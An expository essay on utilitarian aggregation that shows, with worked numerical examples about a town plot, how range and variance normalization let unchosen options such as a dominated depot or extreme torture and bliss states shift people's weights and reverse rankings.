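# How the set of options changes people's weights when normalized utilities are added up

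## Why adding up preferences needs a common unit

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by adding up how good each one is for every person it affects. Many economists and some philosophers measure how good an outcome is for a person by her own preferences. A standard method turns one person's preferences into numbers, but the scale of those numbers is arbitrary. Until someone sets a conversion rate between Ana's numbers and Ben's, adding them together is like adding metres to kilograms.

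Normalization is one way to set a common unit. It rescales each person's utilities so that some feature, such as the gap between their best and worst options, is the same for everyone before adding them up. Range voting works on this principle. Each voter scores every candidate between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest total wins. But the gap between best and worst depends on which options are on the list, so adding an option can make some people count for less than before and others for relatively more, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

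### Utilities from lotteries

Suppose a town has one empty plot and three options for it: a library, a stadium or a car park. (An option is any outcome that people could rank or choose, including a whole possible world.) Ana likes the library best, then the stadium, then the car park. This ranking leaves out how much more she likes the library than the stadium.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to recover that information from choices between lotteries. Suppose Ana can choose either the stadium for certain or a lottery that yields the library with probability p and the car park otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and the stadium if p is close to 0. At some value in between, say p = 0.4, she is indifferent. If the library has a utility of 10 and the car park has a utility of 0, the stadium must have a utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

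Such numbers exist for all her options if her preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions, which *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her preferences must not run in circles. Mixing the same third lottery into two others must never reverse her preference between them. And no outcome can be so terrible that she would refuse every chance of it, however tiny, in exchange for an improvement. She then always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities.

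The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ana's numbers by 100, they become 1,000, 400 and 0. The same lottery still leaves her indifferent, since 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, and every other comparison between lotteries also stays the same. In general, multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) state in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. The ratio between differences on Ana's own scale does carry meaning. Her step up from car park to stadium (4) is two-thirds of her step from stadium to library (6), whatever the unit. But her choices don't reveal whether either step is large or small compared with one of Ben's.

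This freedom is harmless for a single person, but it causes problems once Ben and Cy join her and the town adds up the columns.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cy | Total | Total if Ben's numbers are 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Stadium | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 1,004 |
| Car park | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 510 |

With the first set of numbers, the library wins narrowly. Multiplying Ben's column by 100 changes nothing about Ben, but it makes his stadium win by a wide margin. Multiplying Cy's column by 100 makes the car park win, with 1,005. So the numbers alone do not determine a winner.

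Adding a constant, by contrast, doesn't change the order of the totals. If Ben's three numbers all rise by 50, so do all three totals. The economist John Harsanyi wrote in an encyclopedia entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), that a sum of utilities requires a common unit for everybody but no common zero point. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already written in 1957 that "the arbitrary unit of measurement gives trouble" (quoted by Gonczarowski and Segev).

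### Harsanyi's theorem and its open weights

One might respond by giving up on addition. Harsanyi's best-known result makes that expensive. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) he considered a ranking of lotteries from the standpoint of society as a whole and derived a sum from conditions that few people would reject on first hearing. In the version now most common, there are three:

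- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM conditions.
- The social ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it. (This is a Pareto condition, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.)

The theorem is that any social ranking that meets these conditions orders the options by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

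W(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is person i's vNM utility for option x and wᵢ is her weight, the factor that multiplies her own-scale utility before the addition. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give the formal statement. With the Pareto condition in this strong form the weights can be positive for everyone.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example with fruit to show why the values are added. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. On the moral scale, let the outcome in which both get coconuts have value 0 and the outcome in which both get bananas have value 1. In the first of two coin tosses, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple,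 Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, and each otherwise gets a coconut, so by the Pareto condition the two tosses are equally good. The moral scale also works by expected values. Since coconuts for both has value 0, half the value of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" must equal half the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the value of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Doubling both sides shows that the value of the first outcome is the sum of the values of the other two.

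Each part is a person's own utility for the fruit multiplied by a constant. Ann's constant is the moral value of the outcome in which she gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut, and Bob's is the value of the reverse. The premises require these constants to be positive and to add up to 1, but not to be equal. A moral view on which Ann's constant is 0.5 satisfies every premise, and so does one on which it is 0.99.

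Börgers and Choo observe in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017) that Harsanyi's theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time, and that the weights may change when the preferences do. A planner could give almost no weight to someone who prefers a to b because the planner considers that bad taste. Another planner could give extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, to protect minorities. Both choices are compatible with Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note to his 1955 paper that his postulates left room for further considerations to influence the relative weights.

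Choosing weights and choosing units are the same problem. If Ben's utilities become 100 times larger and his weight 100 times smaller, the ranking stays the same, because only the product of the two matters. One can therefore write Harsanyi's total without weights by choosing a unit for each person that includes the weight, but this only changes the notation and doesn't determine how much each person counts. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi against other critics but accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted utilitarianism, because vNM utility has no unit that holds across persons. "Give everyone equal weight" has a definite meaning only once someone has specified what one unit of Ana's utility is and what one unit of Ben's is.

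### Fixing the weights from preferences alone

Normalization sets people's weights so that a chosen statistical property of their utilities has the same size for everyone. It doesn't need the information outside preferences that some people would use to find a common unit, such as evidence about happiness or a moral judgement about whose needs are greater. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) surveys the candidate properties. It is mainly about moral uncertainty, where a person divides her confidence among several moral theories and has to weigh their verdicts against each other. That problem has the same form, with theories in place of people, and much of the argument about normalization comes from the literature on it.

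Range normalization, also called the zero-one rule, equalizes the distance between a person's best and worst option:

wᵢ = 1 / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ).

Each person's utilities can be shifted, without affecting the ranking, so that their worst option has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. Ana's normalized utility for the stadium is then 0.4, because she was indifferent between the stadium and a lottery that gives the library with probability 0.4 and the car park otherwise. Karni and Weymark use these probabilities to measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another.

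In the table, every person's numbers run from 0 to 10, so each weight is 1/10 and the totals are 1.6 for the library, 1.5 for the car park and 1.4 for the stadium. Start instead from the version in which Ben's numbers are 100 times larger. His range is then 1,000, his weight falls to 1/1,000, and the totals are the same. The arbitrary factor cancels. (Writing 10 for everyone's favourite and 0 for everyone's least favourite, natural as it looked, already amounted to range normalization.)

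Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of their range-normalized utilities. Kenneth Arrow criticized the rule in 1951, before it had that name. Its modern study began with two articles, one by Amrita Dhillon in 1998 and *Relative Utilitarianism* by Dhillon and Mertens (1999). *Relative Utilitarianism* derives the rule from weakened versions of the axioms Arrow used to prove that no acceptable method of combining preferences exists. Börgers and Choo found errors in the statement and proof of the 1998 result and do not know whether anyone can repair them, but there are now several other derivations of the rule.

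Variance normalization equalizes the spread of a person's utilities over all the options instead of the distance between the two ends:

wᵢ = 1 / σᵢ.

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of person i's utilities, the square root of the average squared distance from her mean. Equal standard deviations mean equal variances. Computing the average requires a measure over options, meaning a probability or share for each one. If the three options for the plot have equal shares, the standard deviation is about 4.11 for Ana and Cy and about 4.08 for Ben. The weights are almost equal, and the library wins again. The two rules give different weights when one person's utilities bunch together with a few outliers while another's fall into two distant clusters, because the range depends only on the highest and lowest utilities.

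Both formulas would divide by zero for a person who is indifferent among all the options. This doesn't matter, because such a person has no preference to contribute.

### The set behind the formula

Both formulas need a set of options, because a maximum, a minimum and a standard deviation are always taken over some set. It is hard to see how any formula could avoid this. If we know only that Ana prefers x to y, we don't know how strongly she prefers it, and we can't judge that without a third option for comparison.

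*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) builds on an example by Pearce to show that the result can depend heavily on which options are used to normalize utilities. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x, which gives each of the four 1,001 toys, to y, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure, and dies under x. If utilities are range-normalized over x and y alone, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so x wins by four to one. Suppose the calculation also includes four options that nobody can currently bring about, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. The extra toy is then a minute fraction of each of those four children's ranges, because their ranges now include their own deaths. The difference between living and dying is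 still nearly the whole of the fifth child's range, so y wins easily.

The menu is the set of options available for choice, here x and y. The normalizing set is the set of options used to define each person's unit. The two can be the same, but in the second calculation the normalizing set is larger than the menu. The larger set gives the humane answer in this case, but it also gives a good deal of power to whoever decides which options it includes.

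When the normalizing set is the menu itself, the rule can show menu dependence, meaning that adding or removing other options changes the ranking of two options even though nobody's preferences have changed. A fixed normalizing set, wider than any menu, removes that effect. The ranking still depends on what that set contains, so someone has to justify its contents.

The problem is more troubling because even options that are not serious contenders can affect the weights. An option is dominated if some other option, or some lottery over options, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. For example, a playground on the plot might be worth 4 to each of the three people. No single alternative dominates it, since the library, the stadium and the car park are each worth 0 to somebody. But a lottery that gives each of those three an equal chance does dominate it, with an expected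 utility of about 4.7 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 5.3 for Cy. The options and lotteries that nothing dominates make up the Pareto frontier. The playground is not on it, and a planner who respects the Pareto condition would never build it if that lottery were available.

Adding this playground doesn't change anyone's weight under range normalization, because 4 lies inside everyone's existing range. A dominated option that was far worse for Ana than the car park would change hers. Arrow objected to this sensitivity in 1951, when, as Gonczarowski and Segev report, he called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory". The practical question is how much Ana, Ben and Cy would each count if the town added an option that nobody would choose, and whether the library would still win.

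## Range normalization: how the best and worst options set each person's weight

Suppose someone proposes a waste depot for the plot. Ben finds it as bad as the library, and Cy finds it as bad as the stadium, so both value it at 0. Ana likes it even less than the car park and values it at −2.5. This means she is indifferent between the car park for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of the library and an 80% chance of the depot, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2.5) = 0. All three prefer the car park to the depot, so none of them would choose to build the depot.

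Ana's range used to run from the car park to the library, a distance of 10. It now runs from the depot to the library, a distance of 12.5, so her weight falls from 0.1 to 0.08. The depot lies within Ben's and Cy's existing ranges, so their weights stay at 0.1. The table gives the range-normalized utilities.

| Option | Ana, without depot | Ana, with depot | Ben | Cy | Total, without depot | Total, with depot |
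|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Stadium | 0.4 | 0.52 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| Car park | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Depot | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The car park now beats the library by 1.7 to 1.6. The library's total hasn't changed, but the car park's has risen from 1.5 because the depot has replaced it as Ana's worst option. So Ana loses the library because she dislikes the depot, even though nobody was going to build the depot.

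Range normalization sets the gap between each person's best and worst options to one point. Before the depot was added, that point was the gap between the library and the car park for Ana. Now the depot is her worst option, 0.2 below the car park, so she favors the library over the car park by only 0.8. Ben and Cy together favor the car park over the library by 0.9.

### The point at which a ranking reverses

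Take two people and two options, x and y. Replacing y with x gives person 1 a gain of d₁ and person 2 a loss of d₂, each measured in that person's own units. If their ranges are R₁ and R₂, the total changes by

d₁/R₁ − d₂/R₂,

so x beats y exactly when d₁/R₁ > d₂/R₂. What counts is the fraction of her own range that each person gains or loses.

Suppose a new option lengthens person 1's range but not person 2's. Person 1's gain d₁ stays the same but becomes a smaller fraction of her range. The two options tie when R₁ reaches d₁R₂/d₂, and beyond that point y wins. For example, if person 1 gains 6, person 2 loses 3, and both start with a range of 10, x wins at first by 0.6 to 0.3, and y wins once person 1's range passes 6 × 10/3 = 20. In general, the range has to grow by a factor greater than the ratio of the normalized gain to the normalized loss, which here is 2. If the loss had been 5 instead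 of 3, growth of just over 20% would have been enough.

With more than two people, one option beats another if the total normalized gains from switching to it exceed the total normalized losses. When the choice moves from the car park to the library, Ana gains 10/R, where R is her range, while Ben loses 0.5 and Cy loses 0.4. The two options tie when 10/R = 0.9, at a range of about 11.1. The library would therefore have fallen behind the car park if Ana had valued the depot just over 1.1 units below the car park. If she had valued the depot below −5, making her range longer than 15, the library would have fallen behind the stadium too.

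Lengthening one person's range can reverse a result only if her normalized gain is larger than the winner's margin. This condition is easy to meet in a group of three. In a large town, one person will seldom change the result, but a single option can lengthen many people's ranges at once. If 10,000 people have Ana's preferences, 10,000 have Ben's and 10,000 have Cy's, the library leads the car park by 1,000 points. Each person of Ana's type who values the depot at −2.5 reduces that lead by 0.2 points, so the car park overtakes the library if more than 5,000 of them do so and everyone else values the depot within their existing range.

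Adding an option can lower a person's weight or leave it unchanged, but never increase it, because the range between her minimum and maximum can't shrink. Her weight can still rise relative to other people's if theirs fall. Here Ben's weight is unchanged, but a unit on his original scale now moves the total 1.25 times as much as a unit on Ana's, because Ana's weight has fallen.

Only these relative weights affect the ranking. If an added option lengthens every range by the same factor, every difference between totals is divided by that factor and their order stays the same. If Ben and Cy had also valued the depot at −2.5, all three ranges would be 12.5 and the library would still win. Adding the depot overturns the original ranking when only Ana values it that low.

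### Options inside and outside people's ranges

An added option changes a person's weight only if it is better than her existing best or worse than her existing worst. Peitler and Schlag call an option comparable to a set of others if each person finds it as good as some lottery over that set, though the lottery can differ from person to person. Since lotteries between a person's best and worst options can produce any expected utility between the two, the comparable options are those that lie inside everyone's range. The playground in the previous section is one of them, so adding it changes no one's weight, and neither would adding a thousand playgrounds of slightly different designs that also lie inside everyone's range.

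The depot reduces Ana's weight because it lies below her worst option, and an option above her best would reduce it in the same way. Suppose the town considers a botanical garden instead of the depot. Ana values the garden at 12.5, which makes her range 12.5 again, and Ben and Cy value it at 0. The library's total falls from 1.6 to 1.4 and the car park's stays at 1.5, whereas the depot left the library's total unchanged and raised the car park's. In both cases the car park ends up 0.1 ahead of the library. The garden gets a total of 1, well behind all three original options.

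A dominated option can't raise anyone's best the way the garden raises Ana's. The option or lottery that dominates it is at least as good for everyone, so if the dominated option were above Ana's previous best, whatever dominates it would be too. Dominated options therefore change weights only by lowering somebody's worst.

A new option that someone prefers to all the old ones might itself win. If Ben and Cy each valued the garden at 5, its total would be 2 and the town would build it. The order of the library and the car park would still have changed, but that would not affect what the town built. The reversal causes trouble when the new option loses but adding it changes which of the old options wins.

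A new option can extend one person's range upward and another's downward. A road through the plot might be better than every other option for Ben, who drives, and worse than every other option for Ana, who lives next to it. Both of their weights then fall. Whether the ranking of the other options changes depends on whose range grows by the larger factor and on Cy's preferences.

### Changing preferences and changing the menu

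No one's preferences changed when the depot was added to the options. Range normalization can also reverse a ranking when the options stay the same but someone's preferences about a third option change. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example with two people and three options, a, b and c.

| | Person 1, original | Person 1, changed | Person 2 | Total, original | Total, changed |
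|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option a wins at first, but b wins once person 1's utility for b rises to 1/2. Person 1 still prefers a to b, and person 2 still prefers b to a. The only change is in how person 1 compares b with c. She was indifferent between them, but now she prefers b to c and finds b exactly as good as an even chance of a or c.

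Person 1's utilities are written with a range of 1 in both versions, but the change doubles her range relative to the gap between a and b. Her changed utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 represent the same preferences as 1, 0 and −1. On this scale, the gap between a and b is still 1, and c has dropped from 0 to −1, so her range has grown from 1 to 2. Person 2 loses 2/3 of a range of 1 when a replaces b, so by the reversal condition, a and b tie when person 1's range is 1 × 1/(2/3) = 1.5, and her new range is above that.

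The reversal violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. This condition requires society's ranking of the options in a set to depend only on people's preferences over that set. Sums of range-normalized utilities satisfy it in one case, where each person has only two grades for all the options, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The gap between two options is then either a person's whole range or zero, and adding a third option can't change what fraction of that person's range it is. Adding up the scores is then the same as approval voting, in which the option acceptable to the most people wins. Brandl and Brandt prove that for vNM preferences, under mild conditions on their variety, this is the only case in which any method that treats people alike can satisfy both the independence condition and the Pareto condition.

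Menu dependence is a different failure. It appears in the same example when c is added or removed while everyone's preferences stay fixed. If a and b are the only options, each person gives 1 to her favourite and 0 to the other, and the result is a tie. Adding c makes person 2's range 1.5 times as long in both versions of the example. With person 1's original preferences, c doesn't change her range, so she gains relative weight and a wins. With her changed preferences, c doubles her range, so she loses relative weight and b wins.

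With only two options, the rule is a simple majority count, because everyone who has a preference gives one point to the option they prefer and none to the other. Between just the library and the car park, the car park would win by 2 to 1. The stadium is Ben's favourite and Cy's least favourite, so adding it raises Ben's range from 5 to 10 and Cy's from 4 to 10, and the library wins by 1.6 to 1.5. Adding the depot then lengthens Ana's range, and the car park wins again. The order of the library and the car park has reversed twice without any change in the three people's preferences.

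Peitler and Schlag state the two requirements as separate axioms. Their version of the independence condition covers changes in people's preferences about options outside a fixed menu, while menu independence covers removing options from the menu when preferences stay the same. Normalizing over the menu satisfies the independence condition but violates menu independence, and the reverse is true of normalizing over a fixed, larger set.

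Brandl and Brandt use a fixed set of three options, and all three determine each person's unit, even when the question is only whether a is better than b.

### Arrow's objection

The depot is a dominated option. Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), and according to Gonczarowski and Segev, he was objecting to its sensitivity to such options.

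Arrow had set out the underlying idea a year earlier in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. He wrote that the choice from a given set should be "independent of the very existence of alternatives outside the given set". He asked readers to imagine an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their rankings. The winner should be whoever wins with the dead candidate's name removed from every list. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate happened to die before or after polling day.

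His numerical example in that article uses rank-order voting, in which a candidate gets 4 points for each first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth. Two voters rank the four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, and z comes second with 8. All three voters prefer x to y, so y's withdrawal should not affect x's result. But if y withdraws, x and z tie.

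The zero-one rule does rather better on these rankings if each voter's utilities are evenly spaced. With y in the race, x beats z by 7/3 to 5/3. Without y, x still wins, by 2 to 5/3. Two voters rank y second, so y lies inside their range and its withdrawal doesn't change their normalized utilities, whereas in rank-order voting it moves z up a place on their lists. Under the zero-one rule, the withdrawal changes only the normalized utilities of the third voter, who ranks y last. This change halves x's lead, from 2/3 to 1/3, and with other utilities it could have reversed the result.

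Arrow's illustration and his formal condition do not quite match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* points out that it is natural to suppose the candidate's death changes only the list of available candidates, not how the voters feel. His formal condition instead compares two sets of preferences. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, though others dispute this. The 1950 article contains both ideas. Arrow notes that the independence condition supposes a fixed set of options while people's values vary, and that consistency between different sets of options comes from a separate requirement, that society has a single ranking from which it makes all its choices. The dead candidate and the depot both illustrate this second requirement.

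The distinction matters because sensitivity to preferences about third options is the easier of the two failures to defend. We can tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing them with a third. The abstract of Dhillon and Mertens opens with a quotation to the effect that the independence condition must be dropped if comparisons between people have to rest on preferences alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gerry Mackie objects to the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 US presidential election, the independence condition would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to whether society preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, although Nader was on the same ballot. On this view, Brandl and Brandt's reversal may be reasonable, because Person 1's new preferences about c are evidence that the difference between a and b matters less to her than it first seemed.

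This defence does not apply to the depot, because the proposal gave the town no new information about how strongly Ana feels. She disliked depots just as much before anyone proposed one. If her dislike is evidence that the difference between the car park and the library is modest for her, the town should have taken it into account from the start. If it is not, the proposal should have made no difference.

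A defense of menu dependence needs a reason why availability itself should matter. Peitler and Schlag offer one, using an example from Amartya Sen. A person at dinner may leave the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but take an apple when there are two. Her choice is sensible, because taking an apple means something different when it leaves none for anyone else. They suggest that fairness between people may likewise depend on what is feasible. This reasoning doesn't apply to the depot, because neither Ben nor Cy wants it, and the library is the same building whether or not a depot is on the list. If Ben or Cy had been pressing for the depot, sparing Ana from it might have counted as a concession to her, to set against what she gives up elsewhere.

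With a utility of −2.5, the depot reduces Ana's weight by a fifth. The formula doesn't limit how much a worse option could reduce it.

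## What bliss and torture options do to the weights and the winner

The depot lengthened Ana's range by a quarter. An extreme option, one that at least some people value far above or far below any ordinary option, can lengthen a range a hundredfold or more. Worlds of torture and of engineered bliss are the obvious examples.

The effect is easiest to see if Ben and Cy change their tastes. Ana still values the library at 10, the stadium at 4 and the car park at 0, and Ben now agrees with her on all three. Cy takes over Ben's old preferences: 10 for the stadium, 5 for the car park and 0 for the library. Everyone's range is 10, so everyone's weight is 0.1. The library gets 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, the stadium gets 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8 and the car park gets 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. (This example and the results drawn from it are original derivations from the definition of range normalization, not findings from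 the literature.)

### A torture state that nobody chooses

The options now also include a world in which someone tortures Ana and Ben. Cy is unharmed there and dislikes it only moderately. Ana and Ben value this world at −990 and Cy values it at −10, so all three rank it last. Ana's and Ben's ranges grow to 1,000 and Cy's grows to 20.

| Option | Ana, with torture state | Ben, with torture state | Cy, with torture state | Total, without torture state | Total, with torture state |
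|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Stadium | 0.994 | 0.994 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.988 |
| Car park | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.73 |
| Torture state | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The stadium now wins, and the car park also overtakes the library. Ranked by total, the three ordinary options used to be in Ana and Ben's order, and now they are in Cy's. Every voter ranks the torture state below the original winner, just as every voter did with the dead candidate in Arrow's election.

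Cy's weight has fallen too, from 0.1 to 0.05. But Ana's and Ben's have fallen to 0.001, so a unit on Cy's scale now changes the total fifty times as much as a unit on either of theirs. Switching from the stadium to the library gives Ana and Ben 6 units each, which adds 0.012 to the total, but takes 10 units from Cy, which subtracts 0.5. Two people with Ana's tastes used to be enough to outweigh one person with Cy's, but now it would take 84.

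A much milder option could have changed the winner. The library beats the stadium only while Ana's and Ben's ranges are less than 1.2 times as long as Cy's, so with Cy at −10, any option that Ana and Ben valued below −14 would have made the library lose. A torture state makes the ranges differ so much that no small majority can make up for the difference.

The new weights also apply when the torture state is a real danger. Suppose building the stadium carries a 16% chance of ending up in the torture state, while the library is safe. The stadium's total is then 0.84 × 2.988, or about 2.51, still above the library's 2.5. For Ana and Ben, the gamble's expected utility is about −155, against 10 for the library. Under the earlier weights of 0.1 each, the gamble would have scored about −30 and the library 2. So adding torture to the normalizing set, perhaps in order to take it seriously, leads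 here to choosing a 16% risk of torture for two people so that a third can have a stadium.

This happens because each person's range, from worst option to best, counts for one point, whatever the options are. For Ana, that point is the difference between getting the library and being tortured. Cy loses half a point by getting the library instead of the stadium. So two people in Cy's position losing the stadium counts as much as one person in Ana's position being tortured.

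The −990 has a meaning in terms of lotteries. Let b be the utility of a person's favourite ordinary option, w that of her least favourite, and t that of the torture state. Let q be the largest chance of the torture state that she would accept in order to swap her least favourite ordinary option for her favourite. At that chance she is indifferent, so

w = (1 − q)b + qt, and therefore (b − w)/(b − t) = q.

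The fraction on the left is the share of her range that lies between ordinary options. So when the set includes the torture state, range normalization gives each person an influence over the choice between ordinary options equal to the largest risk of torture she would accept to get the one she prefers. Ana would accept up to a 1% chance of torture to get the library instead of the car park, while Cy would accept up to a 50% chance to get the stadium instead of the library.

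Most people would consider Ana reckless. If she would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of torture, her range would be 10 million, and moving from her least favourite ordinary option to her favourite would add a millionth of a point. A person who would accept no chance of torture breaks one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so she has no finite utility for the torture state and the formula gives her no weight. The closer people come to that attitude, the less influence they have on what the town builds.

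Options like this appear in the theory itself. Gonczarowski and Segev report that Dhillon and Mertens assume a set of options wide enough to include each person's best and worst within a "universal" set. Gonczarowski and Segev also describe a rule that Kaneko and Nakamura proposed in 1979, which measures everyone's gains from a shared worst state, such as the death of every member of society, and multiplies the gains instead of adding them. Multiplying makes the choice of units irrelevant, but the stadium still wins. Measured from the torture state, the gains are 1,000, 1,000 and 10 for the library and 994, 994 and 20 for the stadium, so the products are 10 million and about 19.8 million. The stadium's product is larger because Ana and Ben gain only 0.6% more from the library than from the stadium, while Cy gains half as much.

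### The same torture state, equally bad for everyone

Suppose instead that the torturers also take Cy, who values the torture state at −990 too. All three ranges are now 1,000. The library gets 1 + 1 + 0.99 = 2.99, the stadium gets 0.994 + 0.994 + 1 = 2.988, and the car park gets 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.995 = 2.975. The library wins, as it did at the start.

This torture state is at least as bad for everyone as the previous one, and worse for Cy, yet it doesn't change the winner. The previous state therefore changed the winner because it expanded people's ranges by different factors. Ana's and Ben's ranges grew by a factor of 100, while Cy's only doubled. If the torture state is instead −990 for Cy and −10 for Ana and Ben, the library's lead over the stadium widens from 0.2 to 0.59.

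Equal extremes shrink every difference between ordinary options. The library led the stadium by 0.2 before the bliss and torture options were added, and now it leads by 0.002. This shrinkage is harmless as long as the town adds up exact normalized utilities. It doesn't distort decisions about risk either. If only the library carried a risk of the torture state, the two would tie at a risk of about one in 1,500, and the original weights of 0.1 each give the same figure.

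Shrinkage causes problems when part of the procedure doesn't shrink with the utilities. On a ballot that takes whole numbers from 0 to 10, all three people would now give every ordinary option a 10, and the vote would end in a three-way tie. Any fixed term in the total also matters more. A bonus of 0.01 for staying within budget could not have closed the original gap of 0.2, but if the stadium earned that bonus now, it would win.

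### As the extremes become more extreme

Let E measure how extreme the added options are. Let rᵢ be person i's range over the ordinary options, and let aᵢ be the rate at which her range grows with E. Her range is then rᵢ + aᵢE, and the ratio of two people's weights is

wᵢ/wⱼ = (rⱼ + aⱼE)/(rᵢ + aᵢE).

As E grows, the ordinary ranges become negligible and the ratio approaches aⱼ/aᵢ. If aᵢ is 0 and aⱼ is not, the ratio grows without limit. So when E is large, people's relative weights in the town's choice between a library and a stadium depend almost entirely on how strongly they react to bliss and torture.

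In the example, all ordinary ranges are 10. Ana's rate is 1 and Cy's is 1/99, so E = 990 gives the original torture state. The table also shows a version of Cy who is indifferent between the library and the torture state, however bad the torture state gets for the others, and whose rate is therefore 0.

| E | Ana's range | Cy's range, rate 1/99 | Cy's weight relative to Ana's, rate 1/99 | Cy's weight relative to Ana's, rate 0 |
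|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 | 109 | 11 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 990 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 9,900 | 9,910 | 110 | 90.1 | 991 |
| 99,000 | 99,010 | 1,010 | 98.0 | 9,901 |

If Cy dislikes the torture state a little, Cy's relative weight levels off at 99, where 165 people with Ana's tastes can still outvote Cy over the library and the stadium. If Cy is indifferent to it, outvoting Cy takes 167 of them at E = 990 and 1,652 at E = 9,900, and for a town of any size there is some E at which Cy outvotes everyone else combined. If the town had several people like this, they would decide ordinary matters among themselves, and the others' votes would rarely matter except to break ties.

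Complete indifference to extremes may be rare, but a bounded utility function has almost the same effect. Suppose Cy minds torture a lot, but past a certain level of horror, nothing seems any worse to him. Once E passes that level, Cy's range stops growing while Ana's keeps growing, so the ratio of Cy's weight to Ana's again rises without limit.

### Bliss states that win

A torture state can change the weights and shrink ordinary differences, but nobody would choose to create it, whereas a bliss state can win. In this example, the torture state is replaced by a private bliss state for each person, a world arranged entirely for that person's benefit. Ana's bliss is worth 1,000 to her, Ben's is worth 1,000 to him, and Cy's is worth only 20 to Cy, who has modest wants. Each person's bliss is worth 0 to the others. The ranges are again 1,000, 1,000 and 20.

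| Option | Ana | Ben | Cy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Stadium | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.508 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ana's bliss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's bliss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cy's bliss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

It looks bad that a world made for one person, in which the other two get the least they could get, should score almost twice as much as the stadium and fifty times as much as the library. But the town can also draw lots. If it gives Ana's bliss a 20% chance, Ben's 20% and Cy's 60%, the expected utilities are 200 for Ana, 200 for Ben and 12 for Cy. No ordinary option gives any of them more than 10. All three would choose this lottery over the library, the stadium and the car park. (Equal chances would not do, because they leave Cy with an expected 6.67, less than the stadium. Cy needs a chance above 50%, and Ana and Ben each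 need more than 1%.)

Everyone prefers the lottery to each ordinary option, so any sum with positive weights must rank the lottery higher. The lottery's total is an average of the three bliss states' totals, so at least one bliss state must also beat every ordinary option. Range normalization is therefore not responsible for the bliss states' win, and the win is not clearly a distortion. The library can stay on top only if we give up the Pareto condition or exclude the bliss states.

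Under range normalization, all three bliss states score 1, and so does every lottery over them. The lottery that everyone prefers to the stadium therefore ties with giving Ana her bliss for certain, even though that outcome leaves Ben and Cy with nothing. A planner who looked only at the total would have no reason to hold the lottery instead.

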